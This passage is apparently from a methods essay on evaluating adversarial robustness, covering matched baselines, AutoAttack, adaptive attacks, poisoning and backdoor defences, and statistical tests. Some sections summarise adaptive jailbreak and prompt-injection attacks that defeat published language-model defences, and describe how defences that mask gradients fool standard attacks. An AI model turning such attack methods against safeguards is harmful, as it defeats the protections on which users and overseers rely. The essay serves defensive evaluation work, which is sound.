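Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained the same network for the same number of epochs (nominal passes through the data) and varied only the share of generated images. The attack was 40-step PGD.

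| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The gain of almost 17 points probably overstates the value of the generated images. Wu and colleagues didn't use early stopping, and a large network trained on the same 50,000 images for 1,000 epochs is likely to overfit badly. The best baseline without generated images would use early stopping and strong augmentation.

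Differences in data can also be hard to spot. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) points out that the popular set of one million generated images is the 20% of an original five million that a trained classifier labelled most confidently. If this set were compared with a larger, unselected one, any difference in results could come from the number of images or from how they were selected.

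The gap between two methods can be small when they train on similar data. A WRN-28-10 network trained with the newer decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss and 20 million generated images reached 67.73% on the leaderboard, 0.42 points above the 2023 result with the same network and number of images. A slightly deeper network trained with the same loss but no generated images reached 57.09%.

### Scale

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) kept the TRADES objective and the ten-step attack, and asked how best to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more images. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million images each and fitted formulas that predict the loss from network size, the number of images and image quality.

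The formulas implied that the model that set the 2023 record was too large and was trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network less than a third as large with the same computing budget, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. The comparison is matched for computation but not for data, since the newer run also appears to have used a better image generator. With a larger budget and a larger network, they reached 73.71%.

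Wu and colleagues replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Their best model beat the earlier record in their comparison by 3.9 points, and they also published the intermediate steps.

| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier record, modified WideResNet | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
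| Smaller transformer | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Larger transformer | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Smaller transformer | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger transformer | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

At 2,000 epochs, the smaller transformer was only 0.24 points more robust than the WideResNet, although it had about a third of the parameters and needed less computation per image. Most of the 3.9 points came from a larger model and longer training. Judging by the speeds Wu and colleagues report, the final run took about 16 times as long as the smaller transformer's 2,000 epochs. The study included no WideResNet with a comparable increase in size and training time, so its evidence that transformers are more efficient is stronger than its evidence that they can reach a higher accuracy.

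### The record of 75.28%

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's VanillaBench has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. It combines the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues with MeanSparse, an add-on that removes small variations in a trained network's internal values. The unmodified network is an almost perfect matched baseline because the add-on is the only difference. Compared with that baseline, the add-on raised robust accuracy by 1.57 points.

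That gain disappears under a stronger attack. The 75.28% figure comes from AutoAttack. Because MeanSparse makes gradients less informative, evaluators also ran an adaptive attack that replaces the add-on with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. RobustBench ranks models by their lowest known robust accuracy, and by that measure MeanSparse falls below its baseline on all three of these networks, including the one from the CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

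| Dataset and network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The baseline was fair except in how it was tested. An attack that works well on the baseline but poorly on the new component favours the new component, even if the attack's settings are the same for both.

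Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports 76.4% for the same network, a higher figure. Wang's method replaces the network's last layer with one that compares an image's features with typical features for each class. The typical features depend partly on the other images in the same batch, and small changes can make them jump, which again misleads ordinary attacks. Wang therefore attacked smoother substitutes for the model and also used an attack that needs no gradients. The unmodified network scored 74.1% in this test, so the method added 2.3 points, but it lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points.

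Wang also ran a control on ImageNet. A version with the same extra parts but the usual way of scoring classes was less robust than the original model, so the extra parts and fine-tuning alone don't explain the gain. But the adaptive test on CIFAR-10 was Wang's own, and outside testers overturned a similar gain from MeanSparse. Until someone else attacks Wang's model, Wu and colleagues' 74.97% is a safer candidate for the best result because their network has no such add-on. That result isn't on the leaderboard, where the best entry is still Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71%.

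### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

The choice of baseline also changes how much accuracy a model appears to lose when it is made robust. Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new robust model with older robust models, which doesn't show how accurate an ordinary model would be. VanillaBench compares 186 robust models from the leaderboards with several kinds of standard model. The results for the 98 CIFAR-10 models with the L-infinity limit are as follows.

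| Reference | Typical accuracy of the reference | Mean shortfall of robust models |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | 99.50% | 12.01 points |
| Best standard model when the robust one appeared | 99.50% | 11.92 points |
| Median standard model | 98.90% | 11.41 points |
| Matched architecture, including substitutes | 96.00% | 7.59 points |
| Exactly the same architecture | 96.00% | 7.92 points |

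These figures come from the paper's tables. Some of its captions contradict them, including one that puts the highest clean accuracy on this task at 64%.

The 12.01-point gap is the accuracy a company gives up if it chooses a typical robust model over the best standard one. It doesn't measure the effect of adversarial training alone, because the best standard model also has a different architecture. Matching the architecture removes more than a third of this gap. On ImageNet, it removes more than half, from 17.88 points to 8.52.

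Even the matched figures are approximate. For 94 of the 184 robust models with a match, Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a related architecture as a proxy. For example, WRN-70-16 is compared with the smaller WRN-40-8, which scores 95.34%. Excluding the models matched by proxy barely changes the mean shortfall on CIFAR-10 but lowers it on CIFAR-100 from 17.47 points to 13.96. But only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 models remain, so part of that drop may reflect which models are left.

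Models with the same architecture may still have been trained differently. VanillaBench lists WRN-28-10 at 96.00% clean accuracy, while the standard WRN-28-10 on the RobustBench leaderboard scores 94.78%. The robust WRN-28-10 trained on 20 million generated images scores 92.44%, which is 3.56 points below the VanillaBench figure, 2.34 below the RobustBench one and 7.06 below the best standard model.

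The published standard models were also trained without the generated images that many robust models used. One robust model in the L2 category scores 0.17 points above its proxy on clean images, but robust training may still have lowered its clean accuracy, because a standard model with the same architecture, images and length of training might be more accurate than either. VanillaBench can't provide that comparison because it relies on published results, and Bunzel recommends training the missing standard models under one protocol.

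Robust accuracy should also be compared with a realistic ceiling, because 100% may be out of reach. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team, and the language model GPT-4, the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. They judged 727 of these images invalid, because the attack had hidden the object or made it look like something else. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%. If people classify all the remaining images correctly, average human accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, roughly where the scaling formulas also level off. The human sample was tiny, but the gap between a model that scores 74% and human performance is evidently smaller than the 26 points between that model and 100%.

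### Equal computation or the best tuning

Each method should have the same upper limit on computation, and should be free to stop early or to use the computation for a larger network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training update with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, so random augmentation should get about nine times as many updates under the same limit. Engstrom and colleagues did not make this adjustment in their rotation experiments. Requiring a baseline to use all its computation can be unfair, because PGD training gets worse if it runs too long.

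Training every model with the same settings can be just as misleading. Wu and colleagues found that their transformer reached a clean accuracy of only 75.06% with SGD, the optimiser that suits WideResNets, but 94.35% with Lion, a newer optimiser. To check that Lion wasn't the source of the transformer's advantage, they tried it on a WideResNet. Training was unstable until they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay. Robust accuracy was then 67.42%, compared with 67.31% for SGD. Copying the transformer's settings without that adjustment would have produced a much weaker baseline.

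Letting each method use its best settings favours the method that was tuned more. A researcher who tries 50 versions of a new method and one version of the baseline will probably find an improvement even if the new method is no better. To test whether a method is better in practice, the fairest comparison gives both methods the same total computation, including the search for settings, and lets each use it differently. The researchers should choose the settings on held-back images, under the same attack for both methods.

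To test whether one component causes a gain, it is better to hold everything else fixed and repeat the comparison at several settings. TRADES outperformed PGD training at both strengths of weight decay, which is more convincing than a lead at one. It also helps to compare methods at several training lengths, because a method that wins after a short run can lose after a long one.

### Baselines for each claim

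For test-time attacks, the right baseline depends on which part of the method is being evaluated. Comparing a defence with standard training measures its total effect. Comparing it with random augmentation shows whether searching for harmful changes helps, and comparing it with training on stored attacks shows whether recomputing those changes as the model learns helps. A new version of adversarial training has to beat a well-tuned older version that uses the same amount of compute, which can conveniently be measured in gradient evaluations if the networks are the same size.

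Poisoning experiments need different controls. Researchers who plant the poison can also train a model on the data without it. That model shows how often the attacker's chosen error happens by chance, and how much accuracy a perfect defence could preserve. If the defence is a filter, they should also try removing the same number of examples at random, as TraceGuard did. The undefended model must train for as long as the defended one, because poisoning can work better in longer runs.

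| Claim | Baseline | What must be equal |
|---|---|---|
| The defence makes the model more robust, at a stated cost in clean accuracy | Standard training | Architecture and data, including any generated images |
| Looking for harmful changes helps | Random augmentation | Number of altered examples and the limit on each change |
| Recomputing the attacks helps | Stored attacks | Attack method, number of attacks and length of training |
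| A new method improves on adversarial training | Tuned PGD training or TRADES, stopped early | Gradient evaluations, data and effort spent on tuning |
| A poisoning defence undoes the damage | Training on the same data without the poison | Architecture, settings and length of training |
| A filter removes the right examples | Training after random removals | Number of examples removed, ideally from each class |

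## Experiments that could establish a real advantage

A matched baseline is little help if the attack in the final test is too weak to find either model's errors. A failed attack alone doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. Suppose half of all new defences work, and an attack fails against all of those but also against 80% of the rest. A failure then raises the chance that a given defence works only from 50% to 56%. If the attack failed against only 5% of the defences that don't work, a failure would raise that chance to 95%.

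A success is much more informative, because one altered input within the attack budget proves that the model makes an error there.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is one chosen before the defence is known. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using everything known about it and limited only by the threat model. If the defence then changes, the attacker has to start again. The paper likens a final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data.

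Testing a defence with an adaptive attack is not enough to show that it works, since the attempt may be half-hearted or unlucky. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had all attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

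The same pattern has appeared in research on language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Three of the 12 defences involved training the model on examples of attacks, and these held up no better than the rest.

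The study doesn't rank the defences, because the researchers tested them on different benchmarks. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computation, so the results don't show how much effort a real attacker would need. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. Automated tests evidently can't yet replace people when the model reads text.

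### The four parts of AutoAttack

For image classifiers, automated tests are much better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack because researchers kept testing their own defences with badly tuned versions of PGD. It has four parts:

| Part | What it looks for | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
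| APGD with cross-entropy | The change with the highest loss | Gradients |
| APGD with the DLR loss | A change that leads to one of nine chosen wrong classes | Gradients |
| FAB | The smallest change that leads to one of nine chosen wrong classes | Gradients |
| Square Attack | Any error, by random search | Only the model's output scores, up to 5,000 queries |

APGD removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with a step size of twice the attack limit and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

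The DLR loss fixes a different problem. A model can give the true class such a high score that the computer rounds the probability of every other class to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy then becomes zero too, and PGD has nothing to follow. If z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on are the scores in descending order and z_y is the score of the true class, the basic DLR loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

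For scores of 5, 3 and 1, where the true class has the highest score, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes neither the model's answer nor this loss, but it would reduce the gradient of the cross-entropy to practically zero.

AutoAttack runs its four parts in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones, and counts an image as an error if any part succeeds. The next table shows why it needs all four parts, giving robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each one for PGD training and three other defences, labelled with their first authors' names.

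| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon, 2019 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang, 2020 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao, 2020 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The three gradient attacks give nearly the same results against PGD training. Against each of the other defences, at least one attack fails badly, and a researcher who used only that attack would have reported robustness that the defence doesn't have.

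AutoAttack standardises the attacks, their settings and how they are combined, so a defender can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models from published papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The one exception had originally been tested with an attack that needed far more computation, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of that result.

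### Where AutoAttack overestimates robustness

AutoAttack is still a static attack, so a defence can defeat it without being robust. The *RobustBench* leaderboard therefore excludes three kinds of model that make standard attacks fail: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that classify inputs with some randomness, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input.

AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Square Attack uses less information than the gradient attacks, so it should rarely find errors that they miss. The rule came from the Xiao defence in the table. Restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once cut that model's robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

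Much larger errors can occur with randomised models. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of an adversarially trained classifier and trained this front end very briefly. The combination hid useful gradients even though every component was differentiable, and the reasons are not fully clear. They then made three such models and picked one at random for each query, which also disrupted Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

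Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found a similar gap in a defence that other researchers had proposed in earnest. The defence combines predictions from several layers of a network, each based on randomly altered copies of the image at different resolutions. AutoAttack left it with 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers broke it step by step:

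| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| Also averaging the gradient over the random alterations | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

None of these steps needed a new idea. The original evaluation would also have failed a simple check. In this check, researchers retrain the last layer so that every image has a misclassified version within the changes the attack is allowed to make, then run the same attack. The attack found such a version in only 60% of these tests, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence that the defence was robust.

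These two cases don't cast much doubt on the scores of adversarially trained models. Both defences are randomised, so the leaderboard would not have accepted them. Researchers have attacked the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues for years, and when *RobustBench* appeared, the best known attack on it beat the second best by only 0.03 points. But AutoAttack can miss some errors even in models that meet the leaderboard's conditions, as it did with MeanSparse. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. AutoAttack is a good minimum test, but a gain shown only with AutoAttack needs testing with an adaptive attack before anyone relies on it.

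### Defences that barely beat an undefended model

Weak attacks can hide that a defence adds nothing. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) studied networks that classify items partly by their links, such as scientific papers by their citations. The attacker can add or remove links before or after training. The researchers sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven before running any experiments, so they couldn't pick the ones that proved easiest to break. They also tuned the undefended network in the same way as the defences.

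Researchers had normally tested a defence by attacking an undefended network and reusing the altered links against the defence. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked each defence directly, their summary measure of robustness fell by 40% on average. Most defences showed little or no improvement over the undefended network, and almost half did worse than it in the attacks on whole graphs. The best results came from GRAND, a form of random augmentation, and from a defence that replaces averages with a more robust statistic, but their gains were smaller than reported and held only in some settings.

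The study left out adversarial training, so it provides no evidence about robust optimisation on graphs. Its experiments mainly used two small citation networks, and some defences did better on one than on the other.

### Flaws in backdoor evaluations

Tests of poisoning defences have similar problems. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. More than 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used ImageNet. Fewer than half reported accuracy on clean data, without which a defence that ruins the model can look successful. The newest of the five most frequently tested attacks dated from 2021.

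The reviewers then ran about 2,800 experiments, testing defences from different categories against five attacks. Several defences that worked on small images failed on ImageNet. Only one, Metasift, reduced the attack's success to 1% or less on ImageNet while keeping clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. The others left the backdoor in place or destroyed the model's accuracy. Some of these failures may come from settings that suited smaller datasets, but a company using the published settings would have had the same problem.

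Defences tested against hard attacks still need to be tested against simple ones. One of the defences left BadNets, the oldest and simplest of the attacks, with a success rate of 93.8%. Abad and colleagues recommend testing both simple and adaptive attacks, reporting running time, and applying each defence to clean data to measure the harm it does when there has been no attack.

### Choosing the targets of a poisoning attack

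Researchers who test targeted poisoning usually pick the target image at random. Xu, Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice matters in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026). They used gradient matching to target 100 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, trying all nine wrong labels for each image, with eight training runs per label. The attack succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but it succeeded in every run for 58.67% of the image-label pairs and in fewer than 40% of runs for 17.44%.

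An average over random targets can therefore make a defence look useful when it isn't. Suppose a defence stops every attack except on the combinations where attacks always succeeded. The average success rate would fall from 79% to 59%, but an attacker who could choose one of those combinations would still succeed every time.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues recommend judging attacks on the hardest targets and having defenders find and protect the easiest. By the same reasoning, a test of a defence should include the easiest targets, since a sensible attacker with a choice would pick them. The researchers found two ways to identify these targets without running an attack, one of which is to train the model many times on clean data and record how often it classifies each candidate image correctly during training. Images it often gets wrong are usually easier targets.

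The other method also takes the attacker's chosen label into account. It measures how far one gradient step must move the clean model's parameters θ before the model gives the target x_t the wrong label:

$$\eta^*=\min\big\{\eta>0:\ f_{\theta-\eta g}(x_t)=y_{\text{wrong}}\big\},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_t),y_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

A small η\* suggests an easy target, but the easiest target for an undefended model may not be the easiest for a defended one. In a fair test, researchers would find the easiest targets for each defence separately, then try all of them against every defence. If they select targets by how often trial attacks succeed, they also need to measure the success rate again in new runs, because some targets will have looked easy by luck.

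### Crossing methods, data and computation

A full experiment should compare the training methods under several sets of conditions, keeping each set the same for every method. For CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, it could compare standard training, random augmentation, stored attacks, iterative retraining and adversarial training. Each method would train on the original images alone and on the same images plus a million generated ones. Each would also be tested with a small and a large limit on total computation, including the search for good settings.

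This design is *crossed*, meaning that it includes all 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations. Five training runs for each would produce 100 models. The results would show, for example, whether adversarial training performed best only when the training data included generated images.

Repeating all 20 combinations with poisoned training data would double the number of models, but it would directly test whether a method that helps against test-time attacks makes poisoned data more harmful. The poison should include both altered images with correct labels and patched images with wrong labels, because ordinary adversarial training is likely to resist the first kind better.

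### Separating the attacks

Researchers routinely keep training images apart from test images, and they need to do the same with attacks.

| Set of attacks | Purpose | Possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Produce the altered examples | Ten-step PGD |
| Tuning | Choose settings and decide when to stop | APGD with cross-entropy, on held-back images |
| Held-out | Measure the finished models once | FAB, Square Attack and new adaptive attacks |

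The held-out set should contain attacks that work differently from the training attack but stay within the same budget. Running PGD again from new random starting points would not count, because it searches in the same way. Testing on the training attack alone would have ranked the PDF malware detectors wrongly, and it leaves unclear what GPT-5.6's low failure rate against GPT-Red means.

Attacks outside the agreed budget, such as rotations, need a separate score, because a model that fails against them may still do what its designers promised. Averaging them with attacks within the budget would make the result depend on how many of each kind the researchers included.

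### An independent attack team

The people who invent a defence have little reason to break it, so a separate team should design the adaptive attacks. The team needs the code, parameters and training data, and ideally shouldn't know which method the organisers hope will win. The limits on its working time and computing must be public and the same for every method, for example 80 hours of work and 500 hours on a graphics processor.

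A team that spends too little time on attacks can wrongly conclude that a defence is robust. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour to build a first working attack on one graph defence, but three days for another, SVD-GCN. The SVD-GCN attack reduced accuracy to below 24% while changing at most 2% of the links. A team with only one day would probably have called SVD-GCN robust. Publishing the team's best result after every ten hours of work would help readers see whether the attacks were still improving when time ran out.

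The organisers can also hide a model with a known weakness among the others. If the team doesn't find that weakness, its failure to break the remaining models is weak evidence that they are robust. Every attack that works against one method should then be tried on all of them, and an image should count as an error for a method if any attack on it succeeds.

Successful attacks also need checking. The first version of the "ensemble everything everywhere" evaluation had a bug that let changes to images grow to ten times the permitted size. The corrected version saves the altered images to disk, and a separate script checks them against the original defence. For language models, a person should also read the successful attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did, because an automatic judge can make mistakes.

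### Curves across budgets

Two methods can have similar robust accuracy at one attack limit and very different robust accuracy at another. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares several versions of adversarial training that take little compute, using CIFAR-10. The table gives the robust accuracy of three of them under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

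| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-FGSM | 43.17% ± 0.34 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 44.43% ± 0.24 | 30.32% ± 0.08 | 19.06% ± 1.81 |
| GradAlign | 44.82% ± 0.09 | 30.05% ± 0.17 | 19.60% ± 0.47 |

At the usual limit, R-FGSM is less than two points behind the others. At 12/255 it has no robustness left.

A curve also helps check whether the attack works. With an L-infinity limit of half the brightness range, the attacker can turn every image a uniform grey, so no model can do better than guessing. If the measured accuracy stays well above that level, the attack isn't working properly. The horizontal axis should show the number of poisoned examples for poisoning and the number of attempts for prompt injection.

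Mujkanovic and colleagues summarise each curve by the area beneath it, so that the result doesn't depend on one convenient budget. They measure the area only up to the point where a model that ignores the links would do better, because a defender would then discard the graph. This is useful for ranking, but a defender who expects a particular budget should look at the curve at that budget.

### How much chance can explain

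Suppose one model classifies 71% of 10,000 attacked images correctly and another classifies 70%. If each model was tested on its own random set of images, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71\times0.29+0.70\times0.30}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0064$$

or 0.64 points. The one-point lead is then only about 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in eight.

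Normally, though, both models face the same 10,000 images, and most of those images say nothing about which is better because both models get them right or both get them wrong. Suppose the models disagree on 600 images, with the first model right on 350 and the second on 250. If they were equally good, these disagreements would split like 600 coin tosses, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √600, or about 24.5. The observed difference is

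$$\frac{350-250}{\sqrt{600}}\approx4.1$$

standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 experiments. The accuracies are the same in both calculations. Researchers can do the second one only if they keep the result for every image, so they should publish those results along with the averages.

This works only if the models are tested on the same images. Wang saved computation by testing on a fixed quarter of the test images and leaving out the FAB attack, which gave accuracies about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Models that Wang tested this way can still be compared with each other, but comparing one of them with a leaderboard figure would add about half a point to its apparent lead.

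### Several training runs

The paired calculation compares two particular trained networks. It doesn't show that one *method* is better, because training the same network again with a different random seed gives a different result. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 points and each method is run five times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/5), or about 0.19 points, so a one-point lead would be convincing.

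Results can vary much more between runs at one attack limit than at another. In the table above, N-FGSM has a standard deviation of 0.08 points at 12/255 and 1.81 points at 16/255. GradAlign's lead of 0.54 points at 16/255 is half a standard error. If both methods had a standard deviation of 1.81 points, researchers would need about 50 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the 5% significance level.

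Results in poisoning experiments also vary with the poison itself. Training 20 models on one poisoned dataset shows how reliably that poison works, but not how well the defence handles a new one. Researchers need to vary the targets and the poisoned examples as well as the random seeds.

### What zero successes can prove

If an attack fails in 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be close to 3%. At a success rate of p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is still 5% when p is 2.95%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

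An attack can fail in every trial of a small experiment and still have a substantial success rate. Geiping and colleagues recorded no successes for gradient matching in 20 trials against their simulated-poison defence, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. The attempts also have to be independent, and 100 slight rewordings of one prompt injection are closer to a single attempt.

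Failed attempts put an upper limit only on the success of the attack that was tried, so a million failures by Square Attack wouldn't limit what a new adaptive attack could achieve. Only a proof covers every attack within the threat model, and even the software that checks such proofs can be wrong, as Talluri notes, citing a study that found bugs in three established verification programs.

### A criterion fixed in advance

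An experiment with many attacks, budgets and datasets gives researchers many chances to find a favourable result. If two methods are equally good and researchers make 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 64%. Researchers should therefore publicly specify their main comparison before they train the final models, and treat all other comparisons as exploratory.

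For example, researchers could decide that only a gain of more than one point in robust accuracy at 8/255 matters, provided clean accuracy doesn't fall by more than a point. After the experiment, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the gain. There are then three possible verdicts on robustness.

| Estimated gain | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 points | 1.4 to 2.6 | Better by a useful amount |
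| 0.2 points | −0.3 to 0.7 | No useful difference |
| 1.1 points | −0.4 to 2.6 | Undecided, more runs needed |

The one-point lead with 600 disagreements would not meet this standard. Its interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 points, so the lead is almost certainly real for those two networks but may be too small to matter. A non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equal, because the experiment may have been too small. Concluding that they are equal requires an interval entirely between −1 and +1 points.

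### Results that would favour each method

The strongest result for adversarial training would be a useful lead over both random augmentation and training on stored attacks, with and without generated images and at both compute limits. The lead would also have to hold up when the attack team tested the models. If it disappeared once the team used attacks that don't rely on gradients, the training had probably hidden the errors from gradient-based attacks without removing them.

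Augmentation would save computation if training on stored attacks under the small computing limit scored within a point of training on freshly computed attacks under the large one, with both tested on the held-out attacks. If random changes did equally well, the defender wouldn't need an attack algorithm. Such a result is most plausible when the attacker controls only a few numbers, as with rotations and shifts, so the researchers should repeat the comparison on those.

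Iterative retraining's main strength is that it works with any attack, including one that edits whole files, and the image experiment barely tests this. A second experiment, on malware, would test it better. Retraining on realistic attacks would have a real advantage there if it caught more held-out, working malware than adversarial training on the extracted features, with the same false alarm rate and computing time. If training on the features did as well when the conserved features were held fixed, the slower realistic attacks would not be worth the extra time.

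The ranking could change when the training data is poisoned. If adversarial training performed best with clean training data, but the poisoner succeeded against it more often than against standard training, that would be direct evidence that emphasising the worst examples had helped the poisoner. If this happened with patched images with wrong labels but not with small changes to correctly labelled images, defenders would have to choose a method according to the type of poison they expected.

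The experiment would show no useful difference if every interval for the main comparisons lay within one point of zero and the attack team had found the hidden weak model. If the team had missed it, the same intervals would show only that the methods resisted those attacks equally well.
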